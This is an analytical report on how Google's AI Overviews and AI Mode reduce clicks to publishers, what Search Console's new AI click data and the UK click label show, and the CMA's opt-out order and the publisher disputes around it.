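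These estimates are much lower than 40% because they cover all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries and searches without AI Overviews. If the whole effect came from US readers, search visits from the US would have fallen by 12% to 14%. Anything else that affected English readers more than German or French ones after May 2024 could also have influenced the estimates.

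Chatbots may take traffic from publishers. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked US households' browsing on computers from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household started using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, then fell by about 39% of their earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. ChatGPT rarely replaces the website visits those searches would have produced. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches.

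The effect on total search traffic was probably small at the time, because only about 8% of households used ChatGPT on a computer in the busiest month. If those households searched as much as others and all cut back by 39%, total searches would have fallen by about 3%. Chatbots may matter more now, because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in November 2026 that its search volume had reached one-fifth of Google's.

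Changes to Google's rankings can also reduce a site's traffic, but a site owner can often recognise them in Search Console, because a page's average position gets worse when Google ranks it lower. If the page keeps its position and impressions but gets fewer clicks, an AI Overview is a more likely cause. Ads and other features above the results can have the same effect, so this pattern doesn't prove that an AI Overview is responsible.

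Losses from social media are easier to separate from the effect of AI answers. If Facebook sends a newspaper fewer readers, the newspaper's total audience shrinks, but its visits from Google don't change. The two effects are harder to separate when people look things up on a video or social media app instead of searching, because that also reduces visits from Google.

Most figures from publishers combine the effects of several of these causes. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, a US trade body for publishers, that found a median fall of 10% in visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported a fall as a rise.

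The audience-tracking company Chartbeat found a much larger drop of 34% between 2024 and 2025, according to AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*. Publishers' total traffic fell by only 6%, since many readers arrive by other routes. Neither source separates the effect of AI Overviews from changes in rankings or in how people search.

Figures on "zero-click" searches can mislead in a similar way, because many searches lead to no outside click even without an AI answer. UCLA Anderson Review reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of the searches that would have triggered an AI Overview produced no outside click even when the extension hid the Overview.

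The zero-click rate for search terms with AI Overviews fell from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to Semrush data cited by AdExchanger. People may have started to click more as they got used to the summaries. Google may also have added AI Overviews to searches where people were always more likely to click, which would lower the average without sending publishers more traffic.

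### Which sites and questions lose most

Sites that rank first for questions with short answers are most at risk of losing traffic. The first result gets the most clicks, and a one-line answer leaves readers little reason to open the page. A site that explains what an SD card is will probably lose more traffic than one that reviews twenty of them, because someone choosing a card may still want to read the full comparison.

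A large percentage fall in clicks doesn't always mean many lost visits. *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, by Scrunch, a company that sells AI search tools, found that AI Overviews appear most often in news searches on subjects where people already clicked less. They appeared on 59% of weather searches, where publishers' click-through rate was only 13%, and on 39% of searches about market prices, where it was 22%. But AI Overviews spread from about one in six news searches in February to more than four in ten by June, so publishers can't assume that Google will limit them to subjects like weather and prices.

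Small publishers seem to be losing a larger share of their Google Search traffic than large ones. According to Chartbeat data reported by AllMind, visits from Google Search fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Small sites may depend more on people searching for a fact and less on people searching for the site by name. Changes in Google's rankings may also have hurt small sites more, so AI Overviews may not explain the difference.

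Sites that offer something a summary can't replace are in a better position, because people still have to visit a website to use a calculator, buy shoes or join a discussion. Activity on Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, even rose after AI Overviews arrived. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared forums that Google's AI answers could cite with adult forums that they couldn't. The gain was greater in forums about things people judge by experience, but this advantage shrank substantially after Google introduced AI Mode.

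Reddit is an unusual case because Google cites it often and has a deal to use its content. The study also measured activity on Reddit rather than visits from Google. Its results still show that being cited in AI answers can help some sites, which fits Reid's claim that people increasingly want first-hand views.

AI Mode could be worse for publishers than AI Overviews because it replaces the ordinary results page with a conversation. People in Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group clicked through to publishers much less often than people who saw the usual Google. But many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or got around the extension. Those who stayed may have liked AI answers more than most people do, so the researchers treated the result as exploratory.

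### How large is the loss?

Publishers as a whole have probably lost between 5% and 20% of their visits from Google Search to AI Overviews. The low end matches the result for English Wikipedia in 2024, when many of its readers didn't yet see AI Overviews. The high end is somewhat above the 15% estimated from the US experiment, because AI Overviews may have spread to more searches and AI Mode may add to the loss.

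The range is wide partly because sites differ so much in the share of their visitors who come from searches that now have AI Overviews. If clicks from these searches fell by 39%, a gardening site that used to get 90% of its Google visits from them would lose about 35% of its Google visits. A local newspaper that used to get 20% from them would lose about 8%. Few outside studies separate these two kinds of site.

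The experiment may also be a poor guide to phones, where AI Overviews can fill most of the screen, and to countries where Google shows them less often. The CMA says AI Overviews appeared on a minority of UK searches in June 2025, but it redacted the exact share. If that share is well below the 42% in the US experiment, UK publishers will have lost less than 15%. Google's internal UK figure for the fall in click-through rate would narrow the range more than another outside study could, but the CMA has not published it.

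## Do clearer links bring readers back?

Clearer links can probably bring back only a small part of the visits that publishers lose to AI Overviews. Based on Pew Research Center's click rates, people would have to use the links in AI answers about seven times as often to make up for the loss. Google has tested some of its new link designs but has not said how many more clicks they get. Since 1 December 2026, site owners have been able to see their clicks from AI answers, but not how many visits they would have had without those answers.

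### How many clicks would close the gap?

At Pew's rates, 1,000 searches produce about 150 clicks without an AI summary and about 90 with one. Of those 90 clicks, about 80 go to ordinary results and 10 to links in the summary.

If ordinary results kept their 80 clicks, the summary links would need 70 clicks instead of 10 to bring the total back to 150. A smaller increase would recover part of the loss.

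| Clicks on summary links per 1,000 searches | Total clicks | Share of the lost 60 clicks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Pew's rate) | 90 | None |
| 20 | 100 | One-sixth |
| 40 | 120 | Half |
| 70 | 150 | All |

This calculation assumes that the same 1,000 searches would have produced 150 clicks without summaries. Pew compared different searches, so the true gap could be smaller. Pew may also have missed some clicks on summary links. If the real click rate on those links was 2% rather than 1%, they would need three and a half times as many clicks, not seven.

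The table also counts every extra click on a summary link as a new click, but some people will click the summary link instead of an ordinary result, perhaps for the same page. If a third of the extra clicks replaced clicks on ordinary results, ordinary results would get 50 clicks per 1,000 searches, and summary links would need 100 for the total to be 150 again.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a better and larger estimate of the gap. It found a gap of 230 clicks per 1,000 searches that trigger an AI Overview, even after counting clicks on the summary's links. The two studies measured different things (one person can click several results after a single search), but by the experiment's figures, the links would need to draw nearly one extra click for every four searches to close the gap.

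Most people who no longer click through to sources presumably stop once they have read the answer. A clearer link may attract someone who wants to check a claim or read further, but it offers much less to someone who only wanted a fact the answer already gave, such as the date of the next full moon.

### Does a better link get more clicks?

People are more likely to click a link they notice, as the CMA accepted in January. It is harder to say how many more clicks a better link gets, or whether those clicks are new or taken from another link on the same page.

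Google's most specific claim is that people in early tests were "significantly more likely" to click links with a "Subscribed" label, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs*. Google shared no numbers. Someone who pays for a newspaper probably prefers its links already, so a fair test would show subscribers the same link with and without the label.

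Even a large effect would add few clicks overall. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 searches show a link to a newspaper the reader subscribes to, and the label doubles the chance of a click from 2% to 4%. The label would then add one click per 1,000 searches, compared with a gap of 60. The newspaper might still value the label, because subscribers who visit often may be less likely to cancel.

Google released no click figures for its hover previews either. A preview may reassure people who are unsure where a link leads, but it could also put off those who have never heard of the site.

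Search Engine Journal said readers might be more inclined to click a link placed beside the claim it supports, but not when the answer already tells them everything they need. It also said that a good quotation in a forum preview may send readers to the discussion, or may give them what they would have gone there for. More information around a link makes it clearer but can also give readers less reason to visit the source.

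Comparing click rates before and after a redesign can't show whether clearer links bring readers back, because the rates change a lot even without one. Seer Interactive found that the click-through rate of ordinary results on searches with AI Overviews rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. Google launched its new links in May, but if it had launched them in January, people would probably have credited them with the rise. Seer's figures are also inconsistent. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Seer had earlier put the rate for July 2025 at 0.57% and now put it at 1.8%.

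A good test would show people the same answers but randomly assign which link design each person sees. It would count clicks to outside websites from the whole page, because a new link can gain clicks without the page sending more people elsewhere. Agarwal and Sen varied whether people saw an AI Overview, not how its links looked, so their experiment can't show which link design works best.

### What Search Console counts

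Google launched its AI reports in Search Console on 3 June 2026, at first for only some sites. The reports showed impressions but not clicks. They had reached every site by 31 August, according to *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026). However, Google's John Mueller said they appear only when a site has enough data, Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. The Daily Mail was among the publishers waiting for click data before testing the opt-out control, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

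On 1 December, Google added clicks and click-through rates to two reports, one for AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search and the other for the AI features in Discover. Sanchez found that the Search report already contained about three months of click history, which is enough to compare the weeks before and after Google's October link changes, but not its May changes.

Google's help page *Generative AI performance report (Search)* explains that the chart counts impressions by site, while the table of pages counts them by page. If an answer links to two pages on the gardening site, the chart records one impression and the table records one for each page. If this happens in 100 answers and two people click, the site's click-through rate is 2% in the chart, but the two pages average 1% in the table.

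Site owners can break the figures down by page, country, date and device. Google already includes the AI clicks in the ordinary search total, so adding them to it would count them twice.

With these figures, Google provides the three metrics the CMA listed in its notes: impressions, clicks and click-through rate. It still doesn't provide several things publishers asked for.

- **AI Overviews and AI Mode separately.** Google gives one combined figure. It told the CMA that people increasingly move between the two in a single search, and that separate figures would be volatile. The CMA did not require a split.
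- **Individual queries.** Google sorts searches into topics called query groups. It says it can't show the queries themselves without compromising privacy, because so many of them are one of a kind, as Schwartz reported.
- **The type of link.** The row of news headlines inside some AI Overviews may count as an AI link. Wilson-Beales found nothing in Google's help pages to settle this.
- **Displaced visits.** No figure shows how many people would have visited the site if the AI answer had not been there.

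The combined click-through rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode makes it hard to tell whether new links are working. Suppose a site has 600 impressions in AI Overviews with a click-through rate of 3%, and 400 in AI Mode with a rate of 0.5%. Its 1,000 impressions bring 20 clicks, a combined rate of 2%. If people then switch to AI Mode and it accounts for 800 of the 1,000 impressions, the site gets 10 clicks and the owner sees the combined rate fall to 1%, even though the rate within each feature hasn't changed.

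When Google moved Top Stories into some AI Overviews, it may also have started counting clicks on those headlines as AI clicks. A newspaper's AI clicks could then rise even if it gained no readers.

Search Console cannot measure displaced visits because they never took place, and Google could not change that by adding more columns. Estimating displaced visits requires an experiment like Agarwal and Sen's.

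### Labels on clicks from the UK

Search Console shows how many people clicked, but not what they did next. A publisher can follow visitors with the analytics software on its own site if it can tell which came from an AI answer. The CMA therefore expects Google to provide "a means by which publishers can easily identify those clicks".

Google told the CMA that most publishers could already judge the quality of their visits from Search Console and their own analytics. The CMA disagreed, and chose labels over a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more and each can decide what counts as a good visit. A newspaper might look for new subscriptions, and a shop for sales.

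Before the labels, some clicks from AI Mode did not show up as coming from Google. A browser normally sends a site the address of the page a visitor came from, known as the referrer. In early 2026 the links in AI Mode's sidebar sent no referrer, so publishers' software treated those visitors as if they had typed in the address themselves. Mueller said he would pass the problem on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Sidebar Links Don't Pass Referrers* (2026).

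*Google Testing Appending URL Tracking Parameters To Links In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that by October, Google was testing labels at the end of the web addresses in AI Overviews. Google introduced the labels on 1 December, two days before the CMA's deadline. It now adds "googsrc=ai-uk" to the address when someone in the UK clicks a link in an AI answer.

The most detailed description of Google's label for clicks from AI features comes from LLMO's *Google προσθέτει ετικέτα στα κλικ από AI Overviews και AI Mode* (2026), an AI-written Greek summary of trade press reports. According to LLMO, the label covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features, but its text is the same for all three, so publishers can't tell which one a click came from. Google doesn't add it to advertisements. The label also covers only part of the traffic from AI features, so publishers have to use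 Search Console for the full total.

The label also stays in the link when someone shares it. Suppose someone in Leeds opens an article from an AI Overview and pastes its address into a group chat, where 40 friends click on it. The newspaper's software may record 41 visits from Google's AI answers when there was only one. In *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*, Southern (2026) therefore advises publishers to check the referrer as well. That should exclude the 40 friends' visits, but it would also exclude genuine visits from AI answers if any of Google's links still pass on no referrer.

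The label can help a publisher judge the quality of visits from AI answers even if it doesn't cover all of them. A newspaper can take 1,000 visits that have both the label and a Google referrer, and compare the share that led to a subscription with the share for its other visits from Google. This works only if the labelled clicks are a fair sample of all AI clicks, which depends on which ones Google leaves out. A publisher with few British readers will have few labelled visits to compare.

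Publishers can now check part of Google's claim that AI features send them better visitors. Agarwal and Sen found no such improvement, but they looked at all clicks from pages with an AI Overview. The label identifies visitors who clicked a link in the AI answer itself, and they may well behave differently.

The CMA will have to decide whether a partial label lets publishers "easily identify" these clicks. Publishers could reasonably argue that it doesn't, because the CMA asked in its notes for a way to identify "those clicks", not just some of them.

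### Google's claim about half of all sites

Google said alongside the new data that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features get a better click-through rate there than they do across Search as a whole. If that is right, the other half see a rate that is no higher, so the typical site gets about the same click-through rate from both.

The claim counts sites, not visits, so a hobbyist's blog has the same weight as the BBC. It also leaves out sites that appear in AI answers only occasionally. But the main problem is that a site can be in the successful half and still have lost a large share of its visitors.

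Take a site that appears in 10,000 searches a month, both before and after Google introduces AI Overviews.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which the site appears | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks on its ordinary results | 400 | 200 |
| Searches in which an AI answer links to it | 0 | 2,000 |
| Clicks on those AI links | 0 | 60 |
| Total clicks | 400 | 260 |
| Click-through rate in Search overall | 4% | 2.6% |
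| Click-through rate in AI features | None | 3% |

The site fits Google's description because its AI links have a click-through rate of 3%, compared with 2.6% for Search overall, but it has also lost 35% of its visits.

The comparison looks even better for Google if AI answers take more clicks from ordinary results. Suppose ordinary results had fallen to 100 clicks instead of 200. The site would have 160 visits, a loss of 60%, and its overall rate would be 1.6%. The AI links, still with 60 clicks, would seem to perform almost twice as well as Search overall. A rise in Google's 50% figure could therefore mean that the AI links had improved or that ordinary results were getting fewer clicks.

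According to a second Google statistic, quoted by Sanchez, nearly a third of clicks from AI features go to a site the person hasn't visited from Search in the past year. This could help lesser-known sites. But Google gave no equivalent figure for ordinary results, which also send people to sites they don't know, so it isn't clear that AI answers do this any better.

Google's claims about the total number of clicks are even vaguer. Southern reported that Nick Fox, a Google senior vice-president, wrote in July that AI features send "billions of clicks to websites every week" and that Search as a whole sends billions every day. AI features would supply about 3% of the clicks if they sent 2 billion a week and Search sent 9 billion a day, but 64% if they sent 9 billion a week and Search sent 2 billion a day.

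### What site owners found

Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter on publishing, checked Google's 50% claim against sites whose data he could see. Most had a lower click-through rate in AI features than in Search overall. He warned that these sites aren't a fair sample of the web and did not conclude that Google was wrong.

Even a perfect sample of publishers could give this result without contradicting Google, because Google counted every kind of site. Half of all sites can still gain when newspapers do badly, if enough others, such as plumbers' sites, do well.

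Wilson-Beales called the share of search clicks that AI features brought to a typical site a noticeable minority. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site, but click-through rates fell on most. A lower rate doesn't always mean fewer readers. For example, a site that goes from 1,000 impressions at 2% to 3,000 at 1% gets 30 clicks instead of 20. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) makes the same point about a case where impressions more than doubled while clicks stayed flat.

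His result still gives some reason to doubt that Google's October changes made people more likely to click. Only about three months of click history was available, so both of his periods probably fell between September and December, when Google said it was adding inline links and placing them higher. Perhaps the click rate would have fallen further without these changes, or perhaps Google began linking to these sites in answers that gave people less reason to click.

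The gap was much wider in Discover, where AI features made up a large part of many publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks. Wilson-Beales suggests that readers may get enough from the AI text, but Google may also use AI text for stories that few people would have opened anyway.

Recent articles had a higher AI click-through rate than older ones on the two sites where he compared them. They also had a higher click-through rate in Search overall on those sites, so the pattern may reflect people's interest in news more than anything about AI links.

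Sanchez, whose web agency manages sites for small businesses, got the opposite result from Wilson-Beales. All five sites he compared had a higher click-through rate in AI features than in Search overall between 5 September and 4 December 2026.

| Business | AI features | Search overall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle title and registration | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Bin cleaning | 2.4% | 1.52% |
| Bail bonds | 1.8% | 1.05% |
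| Commercial cleaning | 1.6% | 0.41% |
| Portable storage | 1.2% | 0.25% |

The vehicle registration company got 1,710 clicks from AI features, about half of all its clicks from Google. But Sanchez chose sites that had enough AI traffic to compare, which probably favours those that do well in AI answers. His agency also sells search marketing.

The two results are compatible. A reader who learns from a summary how to register a car or arrange bail still needs someone to do it, but a reader of a news summary may need nothing more from the newspaper. Clearer links are therefore likely to help a cleaning company more than a news site, even if Google treats both the same way.

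Neither analysis covers the period before AI Overviews, so the vehicle registration company's good click-through rate doesn't show whether it has gained or lost customers.

### One site that left AI answers

Cyrus Shepard, a search consultant, measured the value of AI links by removing his own site from them. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes how he used Google's opt-out control for 28 days. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of its total in Search. They fell to zero within an hour after he opted out and came back almost as fast when he opted back in.

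Google had not yet added AI clicks to Search Console, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks in the two periods. He estimated a click-through rate of 0.9% for the AI links (range 0.7% to 1.1%), compared with 0.4% for the site overall. By his estimate, AI features brought about 21% of the site's search clicks from 10% of its impressions.

That 21% is uncertain. If AI results make up 10% of impressions and the overall click-through rate is 0.4%, Shepard's range of AI click-through rates puts their share of clicks between about 18% and 28%. In an earlier post about the test, quoted in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate* (Schwartz, 2026), he put AI impressions at 8% of the total, which would lower the central estimate to 18%.

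Shepard also reported a "halo effect", in which ordinary results got about 2.3% more clicks while the site appeared in AI answers, perhaps because people trust a name they see twice. The evidence for the effect is weak. At the middle of his range of AI impressions, the site would get about 30 search clicks a day, or 840 in 28 days. A 2.3% increase would be fewer than 20 clicks, and chance alone could easily change the total by 30.

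Some of the halo may instead be AI clicks that Shepard underestimated. Search Console recorded only total clicks, so he couldn't distinguish lost AI clicks from lost ordinary clicks. Shepard found the strongest effect on the pages that appeared most often in AI answers, but those pages would also lose the most AI clicks.

The test's strength is that the site left AI answers and then returned, since a general rise or fall in traffic would be unlikely to match both changes. But Shepard had no second site for comparison, and he published new posts during the test. He had also worked to get the site into AI answers, so other sites may get a smaller share of their clicks from them. He calls the results "a directional yardstick" and warns other publishers not to assume the same numbers apply to them.

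Shepard confirmed to Schwartz that AI Overviews still appeared for these searches, but without links to his site. The 21% is therefore an estimate of the traffic the site gets from being linked in AI Overviews that would appear anyway. It does not include any traffic the site had already lost to AI Overviews, which could be far larger and which opting out would not bring back.

Shepard's 0.9% click-through rate suggests that AI links may now get more clicks than Pew found in 2025, because his rate was for one site, while Pew's 1% was a share of searches. If an answer linked to five sites and each had a rate of 0.9%, 1,000 searches would produce 45 clicks on AI links, compared with 10 at Pew's rate. Eight such sites would get 72 clicks, just over the 70 needed to close the gap in Pew's figures.

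Most sites probably do worse than one whose owner specialises in getting into AI answers. Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids this guesswork, but it predates the links Google added in May and October 2026. Repeating it now would show whether the gap has narrowed, although other changes to Search since then could also have affected the result.

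## What can publishers and the regulator do if clearer links are not enough?

Publishers can withdraw their content from Google's AI answers, and the CMA can investigate Google, fine it or write tougher rules. Withdrawal is the only one of these steps that publishers can take themselves, and it removes their links but leaves the AI answers in place. The CMA has refused to require separate crawlers or a separate control for each AI feature, and it has postponed a decision on payment.

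### What the opt-out control covers

The control is a setting in Search Console, and Google includes every site by default. If the owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features, and stops using its pages to ground answers there.

An owner can also exclude one section of a site from AI answers. A newspaper could register its recipe pages as a separate property in Search Console and exclude only those. Google has until March 2027 to offer the same choice for individual articles.

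Publishers need other controls for other uses of their pages.

| What the publisher wants to prevent | Control | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Links and grounding in the AI features of Search and Discover | The opt-out control | No traffic from those features |
| Training of Gemini models, including those that write AI answers in Search | Google-Extended | Also stops grounding in the Gemini assistant |
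| Any appearance in Google Search | "noindex" | No traffic from Search |

A newspaper that objects only to training can use Google-Extended and keep its links in AI Overviews, but this also stops the Gemini assistant from looking up its articles. Many publishers asked for separate controls for training and for these lookups, known as grounding. Google called this "free-riding", arguing that publishers could take the traffic from grounding while withholding the training material that makes the products possible. The CMA saw no evidence that it needed to split Google-Extended to deal with its concerns.

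The order also bars Google from knowingly paying someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but lets it take the same pages from open-source datasets that obtained them legally. The Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and others objected to this exception, and several publishers said the legality of some of these datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that such datasets are open to anyone.

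In February 2026 a senior Google executive called the opt-out a "huge engineering project", according to PPC Land (2026). In June only some UK sites had the opt-out, and Google said it would start acting on owners' choices on 17 June. Some US accounts had the opt-out in July, and Google had extended it to all websites worldwide by 31 August, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported. The worldwide release went further than the UK order required.

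### The ban on penalising sites that opt out

Under paragraph 9 of the order, set out in the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, Google must not downrank or otherwise disadvantage a site in ordinary results for using the control. The CMA added this rule after the consultation because publishers might fear that Google would retaliate, for example by downranking them elsewhere for opting out in the UK.

According to the CMA's notes, as PPC Land describes them, Google can't use ranking signals whose purpose is to push down sites that opt out, and it can't remove those sites' snippets. Google may still promote the benefits of staying in and negotiate with publishers over their use of the control. The CMA also accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect on rankings.

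A publisher would find a breach hard to prove. A site that opts out will probably lose clicks anyway, because its AI links disappear, so the owner would need to compare its ranking in ordinary results for the same searches before and after opting out. Even if the site had dropped, Google could have changed its rankings for another reason.

The CMA could also use its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), which it imposed two weeks after the publisher order. It requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features.

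### What a site gives up

When Google announced the control, it said sites that opt out "will not receive traffic or impressions" from its AI features. Since 1 December, publishers have been able to count their clicks from those features. Wilson-Beales advises them to add up their AI clicks from Search and Discover, but calls the total traffic "exposed" rather than lost, because some of those readers may arrive through ordinary results instead.

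Suppose a newspaper gets 100,000 clicks a month from Google, 12,000 of them from AI features. If a quarter of those 12,000 would still come through the ordinary results, the newspaper would lose 9,000 clicks, or 9%, by opting out. Shepard put the AI share of search clicks higher, at about 21%, when he opted his own site out.

A news site that opts out may also lose its place among the Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews. Trade press reports of this, such as Search Engine Journal's *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, trace back to Shehata's interpretation. Google still hadn't confirmed it on 1 December, according to Wilson-Beales.

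Shehata is probably right, because Google's help page says that links to an excluded site won't appear in AI features, and a carousel inside an AI Overview seems to be part of such a feature. But Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* points out that the page doesn't explain how the control treats an ordinary search feature that Google places inside an AI answer. NewzDash says it plans to test the effect directly.

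If Google removes these headlines, a newspaper could complain that it lost part of its place in ordinary search because it used the control. Google would have a strong answer, because paragraph 9 protects sites only "outside of search generative AI features". The ban may therefore no longer cover an ordinary search feature once Google moves it into an AI Overview. This risk affects only news publishers, and only in searches where Google puts Top Stories inside the AI Overview.

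### Why one publisher's withdrawal changes little

When a site opts out, Google can still answer questions using other pages. Google warns site owners on its help page that content from other sites will remain and "may appear similar to yours".

An invented example shows the problem this creates. Ten local newspapers report the same council budget, and 1,000 people search for it. With an AI Overview on the page, each newspaper gets 20 clicks from ordinary results, and the ten share 30 clicks from links in the AI Overview. Without the AI Overview, each gets 37 clicks. The difference matches the size of the fall in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

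| What the newspapers do | Clicks for the Courier | Clicks for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| All ten stay in | 23 | 23 |
| Only the Courier leaves | 20 | About 23 |
| Only the Courier stays | 50 | 20 |
| All ten leave, and Google shows no AI Overview | 37 | 37 |

Whatever the others do, the Courier gets more clicks by staying. The same is true of every other newspaper, so all ten stay and get 23 clicks each, although they would each get 37 if they all left. The last row may overstate the clicks, because Google could write the answer from the council's own website.

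Agarwal and Sen consider publisher controls valuable, but they similarly argue from their results that an opt-out alone may not solve the economic problem, because people visit fewer websites when the page includes an AI answer.

A newspaper with an exclusive story has more power at first, since Google can't get the facts elsewhere. That power may not last long, because once other sites have repeated the story, Google can use their pages, and those sites would get the links if the newspaper withdrew.

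The CMA hopes finer controls will help. Many publishers can't afford to withdraw a whole site, but some could withdraw certain pages, and the CMA expects wider use of the control to give Google more reason to make participation worthwhile. This is plausible for original research or specialist reviews, but less so for news about the council budget.

### How publishers reacted

Trade bodies and some publishers welcomed the order in public, but Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reported major concerns in private. Many in the industry expected very few publishers to opt out. According to Digiday, subscription and niche titles might experiment with opting out, but sites that depend on advertising would find it much harder to withstand a loss of visits.

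Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents independent websites, called the opt-out "nonsensical" and doubted that anyone would use it. He wanted a guaranteed way to keep content out of training and a way to stop Google's AI from drawing on a site when it writes an answer. The order requires controls for both, so his complaint is about whether publishers can trust Google's controls.

Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media, objected to including publishers by default unless they opt out. Forrest argued that if publishers had to opt in, Google would have to show them why they should. The CMA's Will Hayter has called that debate overblown, since the order lets Google choose either approach. But Google was always likely to choose opt-out, and a default matters most when people lack the information to make a decision.

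Jason Kint of the trade body Digital Content Next also complained that the order affects how Google uses content in future but does nothing about articles it has already used for training. He is correct. Google told the CMA that it couldn't feasibly remove content from its existing models, and the CMA did not require it to.

Publishers were still waiting to use the control in November. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the review site Trusted Reviews, according to Abu-Fadel's summary of a Digiday report. The Economist hadn't tested the control either. Publishers blamed a lack of click data. Google supplied that data a few weeks later, so autumn was too early to judge how many would opt out. Google has to give the CMA figures on how many publishers use each control, which should provide better evidence.

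Forrest also feared that Google would cite low use as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. But publishers may stay in even when they would all prefer AI Overviews to disappear, as the ten newspapers show.

### Separate controls for each feature

A publisher can't leave AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews. Several publishers asked the CMA to change this because the two features work differently and may send different amounts of traffic. DMG Media and the Professional Publishers Association, which represents magazine publishers, also warned of bundling, where a publisher that feels it must be in AI Overviews because they are so prominent has to accept AI Mode as well.

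Google replied that Search is one integrated product. The CMA accepted that separate controls could work, but thought they might be more burdensome for Google and too complicated for publishers. It had also seen no evidence that they were necessary.

The argument about complexity is not very persuasive. Google's control already lets owners make different choices for different sections of a site, and the order will extend this to individual pages. A choice between two named features would be easier to understand than choices by section or page. The technical objection is stronger, because the two features increasingly work as one and may not remain distinct.

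The same control also covers Discover, a major source of readers for many news sites. It removes a site only from Discover's AI features, but David Buttle, founder of the publishers' coalition SPUR, argues that publishers may hesitate to use a single switch that affects several products.

### Separate crawlers

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers to collect pages for search and for AI. A site could then allow one and block the other, and its server records would show how often each one visited. The BBC, DMG Media, Guardian Media Group and the internet services company Cloudflare told the CMA that controls inside Google's systems were a poor substitute. With those controls, publishers would have to trust Google to respect their choices.

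The CMA agreed that separate crawlers would be about as effective as better controls, but not more effective. Google could still pass pages from its search crawler to its AI systems, so someone would have to check what happened inside the company either way. This is a good response to the argument about trust but doesn't address the one about information, on which the CMA simply concluded that publishers didn't need the extra crawling data.

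The CMA decided against requiring a second crawler because of the cost. Google called the idea an extreme structural remedy. Publishers doubted Google's cost estimates, since it already runs several crawlers and both Microsoft and OpenAI use separate ones. The CMA replied that Google's other crawlers are much smaller, citing May 2025 figures that put Googlebot at about 50% of all web crawls, Google's image crawler at 3.3% and its remaining crawlers at 4.3%. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said a second crawler would add little to the load on their own servers, but the CMA found that small costs per site add up to a large one across Google's whole index.

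Technical standards may eventually give publishers some of what they wanted. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* that Google was adopting a control under consideration at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The control concerns training, so it won't help a publisher whose complaint is about AI Overviews. The CMA has said it will consider changing its rule on page-level controls if an industry standard for them emerges.

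### Payment on fair terms

The CMA (2025) identified payment as a problem a year before the order, when it said Google's bargaining position could affect whether publishers got fair terms for their content. It planned to work on those terms, but when it proposed the order in January 2026, it said it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to act. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *The CMA’s SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, saw this as one of several signs of "a reduction in ambition".

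DMG Media and the consumer group Which? urged the CMA to move faster. The CMA answered in June that the order would itself help publishers negotiate. A publisher that can withdraw from AI answers without leaving Search has something to bargain with, whereas before it could only threaten to disappear from Google. The CMA will watch whether publishers secure fair payment and, "if needed", bring forward further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

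How much this helps depends on what Google would lose if a publisher withdrew. If the Courier asks for £10,000 a year to stay in AI answers, Google can refuse and use the other nine newspapers. A national news agency, or a large group of titles that withdrew together, would be harder to replace. The order is likely to help publishers that already have some bargaining power the most.

Better links could even make payment less likely. Buttle thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they voluntarily let it use their content without getting anything else of value in return. The 2026 link changes are consistent with that view, but also with Google's simpler explanation that people find links useful.

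Some critics doubt that any opt-out can lead to fair payment. Todd Davies, a competition-law researcher and former Google engineer, and Spencer Cohen of Oxford University told the CMA that it should require licensing instead. A 2019 EU copyright law gave publishers the right to refuse use of their content or charge for it, but Davies and Cohen argued that Google's much stronger bargaining position undermined that right. Australia has proposed charging large platforms 2.25% of their Australian revenue unless they make deals with news publishers, according to PPC Land. The charge would give a platform a reason to pay publishers even if it could do without any particular newspaper.

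### How the CMA checks compliance

Google must report to the CMA every six months in the first year and then, if the CMA is generally satisfied, annually. A named Google officer must state how far the company has complied and declare that the information is complete and accurate. The reports must include data on the use of each control, copies of the explanations Google has published and a summary of feedback from publishers and others.

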